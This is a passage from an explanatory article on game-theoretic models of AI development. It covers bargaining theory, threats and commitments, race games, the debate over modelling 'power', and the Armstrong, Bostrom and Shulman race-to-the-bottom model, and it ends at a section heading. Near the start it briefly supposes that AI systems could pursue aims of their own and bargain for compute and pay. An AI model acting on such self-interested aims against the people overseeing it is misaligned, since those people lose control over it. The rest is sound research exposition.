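# Models of bargaining, threats and races in AI development

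## The basic ideas of bargaining, threats and races

Strategic models of AI development are simplified descriptions, usually mathematical, of how companies, governments and other parties with conflicting interests affect one another's choices as AI grows more capable. Most come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and nuclear strategists worked out many of the main concepts in the 1950s. People who plan for advanced AI now use them to ask whether the leading developers will race, slow down together, threaten one another or fight.

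### Who bargains, and over what

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the most capable systems. Their governments can fund, restrict or take over that work. Rival states, especially the United States and China, watch each other's projects. Most other states have no leading AI project but will still be affected by the results, and a few of them control something the leaders need, such as the machines that make advanced chips. All these parties compete over chips, customers, access to the strongest models, the speed of development and the right to set safety rules.

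AI systems may also become parties to bargaining, either because people delegate negotiations to them or because the systems come to pursue aims of their own. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives examples of what they might bargain over: how much computing power each stakeholder gets, what AIs receive for their labour, and the written rules for a successor that several parties train together.

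Two ideas raise the stakes of an AI race above those of ordinary commercial rivalry. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. People disagree about whether a lead in AI could ever become that large. Some expect AI that improves AI to turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. Others reply that rivals can copy or steal the work, that factories and armies take time to build however good the software is, and that a state with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce. A model of a race must include an assumption about this, because it determines how much the winner gains and the loser keeps.

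The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used "bargaining" to mean more than haggling over a price. It covers any attempt to settle who gets what when interests conflict, by offers, threats, promises or faits accomplis. Schelling held that most conflicts are "essentially bargaining situations", because what each side can get depends heavily on what the other side chooses to do. Bargaining therefore includes both offering a concession and occupying a piece of territory without a word. A company that releases a model while regulators are still drafting the rules for it has also made a bargaining move, even if the two never negotiate.

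### Outside options and private information

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can make $10 billion together by sharing a data centre. Without an agreement, A would make $3 billion and B would make $1 billion. These amounts are called their outside options. The surplus, or extra value from agreeing, is $6 billion (10 − 3 − 1). If they split the surplus equally, each gets its outside option plus $3 billion, so A gets $6 billion and B gets $4 billion because A has the larger outside option.

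The equal split of the surplus is an assumption. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, considers it likely when talks might collapse for reasons that neither side controls and the two sides are equally patient and equally wary of risk. A less patient side gets less. Muthoo describes a different rule for cases where a party must leave the talks to take its outside option. The option then affects the split only if it is worth more than the party would have received anyway. With the numbers above, two equally patient companies would divide the 10 into 5 and 5, because A would not leave to collect 3 when it could get 5 by staying. If A's option were worth 7, A could credibly threaten to leave, but B would only need to match that option, so A would get 7 and B would get 3. Splitting the surplus equally would have given A 8 and B 2. A modeller therefore has to specify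 how talks can fail as well as what each side gets if they do.

Both calculations assume that each company knows the other's position. But a company may have private information, which is something it knows about its own abilities or aims that others cannot check. In the equal split, suppose B cannot tell whether A's outside option is 3 or 7. If it is 3, A still has a reason to claim 7, because B would let A have 8 instead of 6 if it believed the claim. B knows this, so it discounts the claim and offers 6. If A's option really is 7, A then leaves and gets 7 while B gets 1, for a total of 8 instead of the 10 they could have shared.

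Muthoo makes the same point with the example of a house whose quality only the seller knows. The buyer bids low in case the house is bad, so the owner of a good house may keep it even though a sale would have benefited both. When words alone would not convince the other side, a party can sometimes show that it has a good fallback by holding out through a harmful delay, which is harder for a party with a poor fallback. Muthoo explains some strikes and wars this way. AI developers also have much private information, such as what their unreleased models can do.

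### Commitments, threats and promises

Any division of the 10 that gives A more than 3 and B more than 1 leaves both better off than no deal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, concluded that the logic of the situation often doesn't explain what stops either side from asking for more, and looked for an explanation in tactics. The main tactic is to give up some of one's own freedom. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A seller who sees the contract can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

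The bet creates a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others believe its maker will carry out. Company B could use one too. If B can visibly bind itself to accept nothing below 6, A will take the remaining 4 because its outside option is only 3. B then gets the larger share despite having the worse outside option. But A may do the same. If both companies bind themselves to demand 6, their demands add up to 12, which is more than the 10 available, so no deal is possible and A gets 3 and B gets 1.

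A threat is a conditional commitment. Schelling defines it as a statement that you will do something if the other party acts in a certain way, even though you would clearly prefer not to do it when the time came. If you would want to do it anyway, he calls the statement a warning. For example, telling a trespasser that you will shoot is normally a threat, while telling them that you will call the police is a warning. Similarly, suppose an AI company tells a government that it will move its research abroad if a certain rule passes. If the company would be better off abroad under the rule, it is only informing the government of its interests. If it would be better off staying, it is making a threat, and the government has to judge whether the company has committed itself to carrying it out.

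A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other party welcomes, though Schelling admits that the exact boundary between promises and threats is not obvious. People need promises when an agreement leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. Threats usually depend on promises too. The threat of a relentless hunt will not bring a spy forward unless the hunters also promise immunity to spies who confess, and a state that expects an attack whether or not it complies has no reason to comply. A successful promise is more of a burden to its maker than a successful threat, because the promise has to be kept while the threat never has to be carried out.

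Schelling argues that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the party making it more than the target. A driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat works if the other driver believes it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, agrees and describes three ways to gain credibility: cutting off one's own freedom of action, changing one's own future payoffs, and manipulating the risk that events get out of control. Dividing a large undertaking into small steps can also help. Schelling suggests that two parties who would not trust each other with a million dollars might each pay in a little at a time, since neither then risks more than one instalment. The bargaining model of war is a theory of why states fight when a settlement would have left both better off. In this model, the two main obstacles to peace are private information and promises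 that nobody can believe.

### Three simple games

Most models use the Nash equilibrium to predict what parties will do when each is guessing at the other's choice. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players may choose at random among their options. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give a simple test of whether strategies are in equilibrium, which is that if all the players announced them at once, nobody would want to reconsider. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

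Three small games come up often in writing about AI. In each table below, two AI projects choose between racing (developing AI as fast as possible) and pacing (holding development back so that safety work can keep up). The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with project A's ranking first.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

| | B paces | B races |
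|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only equilibrium is for both projects to race, though each would rather both slowed down than both raced. Such an AI race would continue even if each project knew that the other was willing to slow down, because each would then take the chance to get ahead.

In the **trust dilemma**, also called a stag hunt, each side wants to pace if the other paces and to race if the other races.

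| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here there are two equilibria, one in which both sides pace and one in which both race. Two AI projects in this position would race only if they doubted that the other would pace, and reliable evidence that the other side was pacing would be enough to stop them. Some analysts believe that the United States and China are in this position.

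In **chicken**, the worst outcome for each side is that neither gives way.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Schelling's version, two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. In each of the two equilibria without random choice, one side races and the other gives way, but the payoffs do not determine which side does which. In an AI race of this form, each project would press on, hoping that the other would back down before a disaster that both feared more than losing.

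The tables differ only in the order of the numbers, so which one fits an AI race depends on that order, and people who agree on the facts of the race can still disagree about it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all mental work, as a prisoner's dilemma. It then disputes the payoffs, arguing that the risks of racing make it a bad choice even for a selfish state. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number representing the strength of the rivalry. A country that pauses alone therefore loses security. But if two equal countries both race, each ends up with security equal to (1 − ψ) times its capability, and by that measure racing leaves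 them worse off only if ψ is greater than 1. If ψ is less than 1, the dilemma must come from the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, which the security measure does not include.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that is a dilemma only if the players count the risk of disaster that builds up over the whole race. In each round, two players choose safe or unsafe development. If both choose safe, they get 1 each, and if both choose unsafe, they get 2 each. If only one chooses unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Each player does better by choosing unsafe, whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But a single round is not a dilemma, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, a pattern game theorists call Deadlock. Over the whole race, two players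 who always choose safe can expect 59 each, while two who always choose unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they escape disaster. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent.

Real situations are seldom easy to match to a single game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) links capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken. Cobben and colleagues also had a language model match 604 AI risks to six standard games, and it matched each risk to three of them on average. They told the model to match generously, so the figure probably overstates the ambiguity, but some of it is surely real. Two-by-two games also leave out timing, reputation, private information and third parties, as they acknowledge.

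### What a strategic model is for

A model can be used to predict what parties will do, to explain why something happens, or to advise someone on what to do, and a model that is good for one of these purposes may not be good for the others. The prisoner's dilemma began as a test of prediction. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment to show that people would not necessarily play the Nash equilibrium. Holt and Roth report that in that experiment and many since, players often managed some cooperation that the equilibrium rules out. The game still helps to explain why cooperation is so hard to keep up. Equilibrium is also useful for giving advice, because if an adviser recommends anything else to all the players, at least one of them would do better to ignore the recommendation.

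That reasoning assumes that the players can foresee one another's choices, and DiGiovanni does not assume that AI systems will coordinate on an equilibrium. Models of AI races, threats and agreements have different purposes. Some are meant to forecast how much safety competing teams will give up, some to explain how parties who all want to avoid a disaster could still end up in one, and others to recommend a policy to a particular government or company.

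## Whether "power" is too vague to model

People who discuss AI races often talk about power, for example when they predict that AI will shift power between states. The games and bargaining examples above contain outside options, information and commitments, but no quantity called power. In 2021, several people on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who study the risks of advanced AI discuss their work, argued about whether a model can use the idea of power.

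### The exchange of 2021

The AI researcher Andrew Critch began this debate with *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, which argued that the forum's readers had become biased towards ignoring power dynamics, especially among many AI systems serving many different people. Critch suggested several causes. Some early writers on AI risk had deliberately avoided asking whose values an AI would serve, for fear of setting companies and states against each other. Researchers had also started from the simplest case, one AI serving one person, and may then have defended that framing too hard against critics who dismissed AI risk altogether. A much-cited essay on the forum had warned that people reason badly about politics, which may have led some readers to avoid thinking about politics.

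One commenter thought the argument decent but disliked the phrase "power dynamics" and proposed "bargaining dynamics" instead. The commenter compared power, as political scientists use the term, to a principal component, a statistical summary that may correlate with outcomes but doesn't help in building a "gears-level" model. On the forum, that term means a mechanistic model, one that shows which parts of a situation cause which results, so that one can work out what would happen if a part changed. DiGiovanni likewise calls for mechanistic explanations of bargaining between AIs.

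Statisticians use principal components to reduce many measurements to a few. Suppose a researcher records the computing power and cash of a hundred AI companies, puts both on a common scale, and finds a correlation of 0.8, so that companies with a lot of one usually have a lot of the other. The first principal component is the sum of the two numbers, apart from scaling. It accounts for 90 per cent of the variation among the companies, since (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9.

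A single power score is a good summary of a company's chips and cash when the two are closely correlated, but a company with plenty of chips and average cash gets the same score as one with plenty of cash and average chips. The first can train a bigger model, while the second can hold out longer in a dispute. If a company's score falls, nobody can tell from the score alone which ability it has lost. The score would also become a worse summary if a government seized some companies' chips but left their cash alone, because that would weaken the correlation.

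### One division, four causes

In the earlier bargaining example, companies A and B had outside options of $3 billion and $1 billion, and an equal split of the surplus gave them $6 billion and $4 billion. Suppose A now gets $7 billion and B gets $3 billion. At least four different changes could have produced this result, though it would be natural to describe any of them as A gaining power.

| What changed | What A and B get if talks fail | What they lose jointly if talks fail |
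|---|---|---|
| A's outside option rose from 3 to 5 | 5 and 1 | 4 |
| B's outside option fell from 1 to −1 | 3 and −1 | 8 |
| A became more patient than B and now gets two-thirds of the surplus | 3 and 1 | 6 |
| A bound itself to accept nothing below 7 | 3 and 1 | 6 |

In the first case, A may have found another partner, so a breakdown would hurt A less. In the second, A may have found a way to damage B's business, so a breakdown would hurt B more. An adviser to B would need to know which case applied, because protecting the business from damage would help B in the second case but not in the first. Raising money to wait longer would help B in the third case, but not in the fourth if A really is bound, because B would have had to bind itself first.

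The same change can also matter in one negotiation and not in another. Under Muthoo's rule for talks that a party must leave to take its outside option, neither raising A's option to 5 nor lowering B's to −1 would change the split of 5 and 5.

In other comments on *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, objected that Critch had conflated two activities. The first is studying how conflict works and how it affects people's ability to get things they all want. The second is working out how to shift the balance of power, and acting on the answer. Christiano believed that people working on AI alignment did a lot of the first and avoided the second. Christiano roughly guessed that under 2 per cent of the work at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, was on situations with several AIs, compared with 10 to 20 per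 cent in the forum's wider community. Critch replied that the average AI researcher was the wrong comparison, because the people who will shape the future are those most skilled at shifting the balance of power. Critch also suspected that people avoided even thinking about the subject because they feared being manipulated.

A single model can serve both activities. Someone who studies conflict wants to make a breakdown less likely or less costly, and someone who works for A wants to get from 6 to 7. But the two are hard to separate mathematically, because A's attempt to get more can change what both sides stand to lose. When A gets its extra 1 by threatening B's business, the joint loss from a breakdown rises from 6 to 8. Christiano separated them mainly for the practical reason that conversations about making AI safe come under social pressure to turn into arguments about who should be in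 charge.

### How well measures of power predict

A summary that hides causes might still be useful if it predicted well, and political scientists have tested this on disputes between states. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as A's ability to get B to do what B would not otherwise do. *The Balance of Power and War*, a teaching text on the statistics of war, points out that this is almost impossible to measure between countries because nobody can observe what B would have done without A's influence. Researchers therefore mostly use a substitute, the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population.

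The capability ratio compares two states' scores on this index. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes turn out. They then trained a machine-learning model on the same underlying data to estimate each side's chances, and the resulting score predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude. When they replaced the standard measure with this score in 18 other analyses of pairs of states, the fit usually improved, including on data not used to estimate the statistical models.

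Since both measures draw on the same data, the standard index must lose much useful information when it adds the six shares together. It gives a percentage point of the world's steel the same weight as a percentage point of the world's soldiers, whoever the opponent is. This partly supports the commenter's objection, but the better score is also a single number, and it does not explain why one side would win. Because the standard index is close to guessing, even a tenfold improvement on it may leave many disputes wrongly predicted.

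Other researchers estimate states' abilities from the record of who won. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. In the model, a state with ability a beats a state with ability b with probability a / (a + b), so a state with ability 6 would beat one with ability 3 two times in three. The method can test whether, say, democracies win more often. But it would be circular to explain a victory by the winner's greater ability, because the abilities are estimated from victories. *Deficiency of Disparity* argues that one theory of great-power rivalry has trouble predicting particular conflicts because it relies on broad measures of national power. The paper's case studies point to narrower causes such as military doctrine, readiness and the ability to send forces over a distance.

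*The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice of measure as less of a problem, because the common measures correlate strongly with one another. Its analysis of disputes from 1816 to 2014 gives a different reason for caution. The stronger state in a pair is more likely to start a fight, which fits the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace. But a separate analysis of whether pairs fight at all shows that unequal pairs fight less, which fits the rival theory. Both findings could be true if unequal pairs seldom fight and the stronger state starts most of the fights that do occur. In both analyses, however, the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the predicted chance of conflict.

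Splitting power into parts seems to work better. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2023) separates an ethnic group's military power, m, from its political power, p. Military power is the group's chance of winning a war against the government, and political power is its share of what the country has to divide in peacetime. If the total to divide is S and the group would lose c by fighting, it gets pS in peace and expects mS − c from a war. It therefore rebels if c is less than (m − p)S. A government facing a group with more political than military power may attack it for the same reason.

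Suppose m and p add up to 0.7 for each of three groups, S is 10, and a war costs each side 2. A group with m = 0.5 and p = 0.2 gets 2 in peace and expects 3 from war, so it rebels. A group with m = 0.2 and p = 0.5 has no reason to rebel, but its government gets 5 in peace and expects 6 from war, so the government attacks. A group with 0.35 of each lives in peace because neither side would gain by fighting. A score that added the two kinds of power would be 0.7 for all three groups.

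To test the idea, Morelli and colleagues adapted Carroll and Kenkel's method to groups in Africa and the Middle East between 1992 and 2012. Groups with a large mismatch were 30 to 50 per cent more likely to be in conflict with their government. They do not claim to have shown that the mismatch caused the conflicts, and their measure of military power is rough because it counts the side with fewer deaths relative to its population as the winner. But Carroll and Kenkel found a similar pattern between states when they repeated an earlier study with their new score. Conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement was much stronger.

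### Power that rests on expectations

Another commenter in the 2021 exchange countered that mechanistic models alone do not explain power very well, because power is partly recursive. A may be strong because B obeys, and B obeys because A seems strong. Everyone is trying to judge who is powerful, and their judgements affect who is, much as a rumour can start a stampede. This commenter thought that game theory was still far from describing most of the cases that matter. The first commenter disagreed, saying that introductory game theory is not enough but that Schelling's work covers stampedes of this kind, as well as threats and the willingness to take risks.

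A small model can capture recursive power. Suppose a regulator orders ten AI companies to stop a certain kind of training, and obeying would cost each company $30 million. The regulator has enough staff to prosecute only one company, which it would pick at random from those that disobeyed and fine $100 million. If the other nine obey, a company that disobeys is certain to be fined, so it obeys too. If the other nine disobey, its expected fine is only $10 million, so it disobeys. All ten obeying and all ten disobeying are therefore both Nash equilibria. The regulator has the same staff and legal authority in each, and only the companies' expectations of one another differ.

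In the model, a company that expects two others to disobey faces an expected fine of about 33 if it joins them, so it obeys. If it expects three others to disobey, the expected fine falls to 25 and it disobeys. A false rumour that three companies will disobey could therefore be enough to make the other seven disobey, and the three would then disobey too.

Part of the recursion argument still holds, because the model does not predict which equilibrium will occur. Predicting that would require evidence about what the companies believe, and beliefs can change much faster than budgets or staff.

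*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) also builds on Schelling's ideas about risk, modeling confrontations in which each side raises the risk of disaster until one gives way. In its model, making each step less dangerous does not change the chance of a peaceful end, because the parties escalate further. Hotlines and better early warning may still help in ways that the model leaves out. Lowering the stakes makes peace more likely, though it does not always leave the parties better off. If the two sides are alike, helping each judge more accurately what it would gain by winning makes peace more likely and benefits both. Asking which side has more power would not distinguish the effects of these three changes.

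Bowen, Hwang and Krasa (2022), in *Personal Power Dynamics in Bargaining*, make perceived power part of the model. One party, the setter, makes proposals on a series of issues, and the other, the responder, can accept or reject them. After a rejection, the setter can try to impose its preferred outcome, and its chance of success depends on its "personal power". Neither side knows at first how great this power is, but both learn about it as the deadlock continues. They compromise when the setter appears moderately powerful and end up in gridlock when it appears very powerful or very weak. The gridlock probably occurs because a setter who expects to succeed has little reason to settle for less, and a responder who expects the setter to fail has little reason to concede.

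Bowen and colleagues also find that difficult issues can produce more compromise, because the parties prefer to avoid testing the setter's power. The model defines "power" exactly, as the chance of getting one's way by force of will after a refusal, and shows what happens as beliefs about that chance change. The model doesn't cover why some setters are more likely to succeed than others.

### Two attempts at a definition

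Another proposal on LessWrong divides power into dominance, bargaining power and the ability to get what one wants. Dominance is about who backs down to whom, and it tends to form a ranking, so if B backs down to A and C backs down to B, C will also back down to A. Bargaining power is the ability to get things from others in trade, and in practice it mostly means money. Dominance and bargaining power don't always go together. The fifteenth-century Chinese emperor Zhu Di received shows of submission from foreign envoys and often sent them home with gifts worth more than the ones they had brought. The third kind covers things that neither rank nor money can obtain. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year that the English farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his family from it by infecting them with cowpox.

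These distinctions are useful, but they do not provide a quantity that can represent power in a model of an AI race. Money can stand for bargaining power only if there are enough parties and enough goods for everything to have a market price. Two states negotiating over a pause, or a handful of companies that all depend on one supplier of chipmaking machines, are far from meeting those conditions. A and B in the example above have no market price to determine how they divide the 10. The proposal also treats dominance as a crude instinct that more capable agents, such as future AIs, would not rely on much. One reader replied that dominance underlies defence, law and taxation and will remain important however intelligent the parties are.

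Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* takes a more mathematical approach, starting from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. It extends a measure called POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word, from one agent to several. A player's POWER is the best expected result it could get for each goal it might have, averaged over those goals, with the other players' strategies held fixed. Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

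In the simple game of matching coins, two players each show a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so the payoffs always add up to 0. If both always show heads, the first player can get 1 by carrying on and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. In equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can then do better than 0 on average, so the sum is 0. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as players improve, because each loses the chance to exploit the others' mistakes. One reader found this obvious at first, but liked it more after working through the proof.

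The theorem does not cover most situations in this field, because bargaining is seldom constant-sum. For example, A and B share 10 if they agree but only 4 if they do not. POWER also takes the other side's behaviour as given. In the game of chicken set out earlier, A can get 4 if B paces but only 2 if B races, so A's POWER depends on what B does. A bargainer's main problem is how to influence the other side's choice. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, acknowledged this limit in the discussion of *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. A driver gains a kind of power by convincing the other driver that he will tear off his own steering wheel, but Turner placed this kind of power outside the project's scope.

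### Parties that cannot walk away

Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) makes the opposite complaint, that theories built on bargaining leave power out. It criticizes political science work that borrows its framework from economics and explains institutions as voluntary agreements for mutual benefit. In a market, someone who expects to lose from an arrangement can walk away, so an arrangement that survives should benefit everyone in it. People who lose a vote cannot walk away unless they leave the country, and the winners, knowing this, can impose what they like.

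Moe accepts that the winners cooperate. To create a government agency, the members of a legislative majority must agree on its design and find terms that its officials will accept. Both agreements benefit everyone who makes them, but the result also binds people who had no part in either, and the prospect of imposing it on them is a large part of why the winners cooperate. Economists might answer that losers can pay winners to drop a harmful policy. Moe replies that such deals are usually too hard to arrange and enforce, and that even when one succeeds, the losers have paid merely to keep what they already had.

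Moe finds the same gap in a well-known account of how parliament gained power in seventeenth-century England. The kings had trouble borrowing because nobody could hold them to a promise to repay. Limits on royal power made their promises credible, which benefited both the kings and their lenders. But the kings fought against those limits, and it took violence and revolution to settle the dispute, even though the result sounds like a bargain.

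A bargaining model can represent some of this. Suppose B could count on a payoff of 4 until A's allies passed a law that leaves B with −1 unless it reaches a deal with A. B now accepts a deal worth 3 because 3 is better than −1, but it is worse off than before the law. The model represents this correctly as long as the modeller distinguishes what B gets without a deal from what B had before the law. Explaining how A's allies were able to pass the law would require a second model, of the legislature.

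People outside the negotiation are easy to overlook. If A and B gain 6 between them by building their data centre, and the people who live nearby lose 8, A and B both benefit but the overall total falls by 2. When a few companies or two governments negotiate over AI, most of the world is in the same position as those neighbours.

### What survives of the objection

The commenter was right that an overall score of power is too vague to use for giving advice or working out what a change would do. But some quantities called power are precise enough to model, such as a group's chance of winning a war or a setter's chance of imposing a decision. "Bargaining dynamics" is no clearer than "power dynamics" until someone specifies the outside options, the ways talks can fail, what each party knows and expects, and which commitments the others would believe. By Moe's argument, the list should also include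 the people who must live with the result without having agreed to it.

Suppose someone predicts that AI will give the United States power over China. If they mean that the United States could win a war, China could respond with weapons. If they mean that the United States could do without Chinese goods for longer than China could do without American chips, China could respond by making its own chips. If they mean only that other governments expect the United States to come out ahead and are choosing sides accordingly, a single impressive Chinese model might be enough to change those governments' minds.

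## A race in which teams give up safety for speed

In the best-known model of an AI race, each team has a fixed capability and chooses its level of safety, and there is no overall measure of power. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented this model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits them with the first formal account of how competition to build superintelligence could become a race to the bottom on safety. Later researchers have built on their model.

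### How a team wins

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

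Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so that it scores 0.6. A rival with a capability of only 1.2 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.4, which gives a score of 0.8. The weaker team then wins the race, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

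The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it can outweigh any difference in capability if they range from 0 to 0.5.

### Teams that know nothing

The model is simplest to solve when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

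Since no team has information that distinguishes it from the others, we can look for an equilibrium in which all teams choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. This helps only if its capability was below that of its best rival by less than ε. Whatever the best rival's capability, the chance of this is about ε/μ, so the team's chance of winning rises by about that much however many rivals it has.

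By winning, the team gets s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore εes/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity, e, doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

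### Teams that know more

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information).

With private information, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/k, where k = en − e + 1, or complete safety if x is at least k. More capable teams are therefore safer, and the most capable team always wins.

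With public information, the strongest team also wins, but its safety depends only on Δ, its lead over the second team. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. For example, if the lead is 0.4 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.8. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.4, and winning that way would be worth 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because the second team then gets half of 0.8. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better to overtake.

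Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/k | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

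In a race between two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, μ/(en) is 1, so both teams are completely safe if they know nothing. With private information, k is 2 and the winner's safety is half its capability. The stronger team has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3. With public information, the average lead is 2/3, but any lead beyond 1 adds no safety because safety cannot rise above 1. The winner's average safety is therefore 7/12, and the chance of disaster is 5/12.

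| Two teams, μ = 2 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The teams are worse off when they have more information. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff before the race begins. When two teams have an enmity of 1, this payoff is half the chance that the winner's AI succeeds, so it falls from 0.50 with no information to 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information. Yet a team would gain by secretly learning its own capability while its rival stayed ignorant. Both teams therefore have a reason to find out, even though they would prefer that neither did.

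### Why information hurts

A team that knows it is weak risks less by cutting safety than a team that knows nothing about capabilities, because its chance of winning is already below average. In the example with e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 will win only a quarter of the time, so it chooses a safety level of 0.25. This usually does no harm, because a stronger and safer team wins, but if both teams are weak, the winner will be a team that has cut safety.

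When information is public, the danger comes from close races. Two very capable teams that are almost level will both give up nearly all their precautions, although either could have been careful if it had not known how close the other was.

When capability matters a great deal, close races are still fairly common, but it is very unlikely that every team is weak. As μ grows, the risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ with public information and to 1/μⁿ with private information. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 10, the formulas give a risk of 9.7 per cent with public information and 1.3 per cent with private information.

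Having no information is always safest in this model, but private information is sometimes more dangerous than public information. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with no information, 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep information secret otherwise. They add that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

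These results concern information about who is ahead. Teams in the model already know exactly how much risk each level of safety carries, so it doesn't cover a company that discovers its system is more dangerous than it had thought. Such a company might well become more careful, but a team in the model couldn't, because each team chooses its level of safety once and keeps to it.

AI companies today fall between the private and public cases, since rivals can test their released models but often know little about their internal ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that react to one another over time and learn about each other's progress after a delay.

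### When another team helps

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Extra rivals lower each team's chance of winning, so a team with no information has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. When information is public, more teams tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. But a team of any given capability also takes more risk when it has more rivals. Which effect is larger depends on μ. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent if μ = 2, but lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent if μ = 5. If the teams could see one another's capabilities, the same change at μ = 5 would raise the risk from 9.7 to 21.9 per cent.

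Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams is usually the better policy. Splitting a team would help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

### Races that luck can decide

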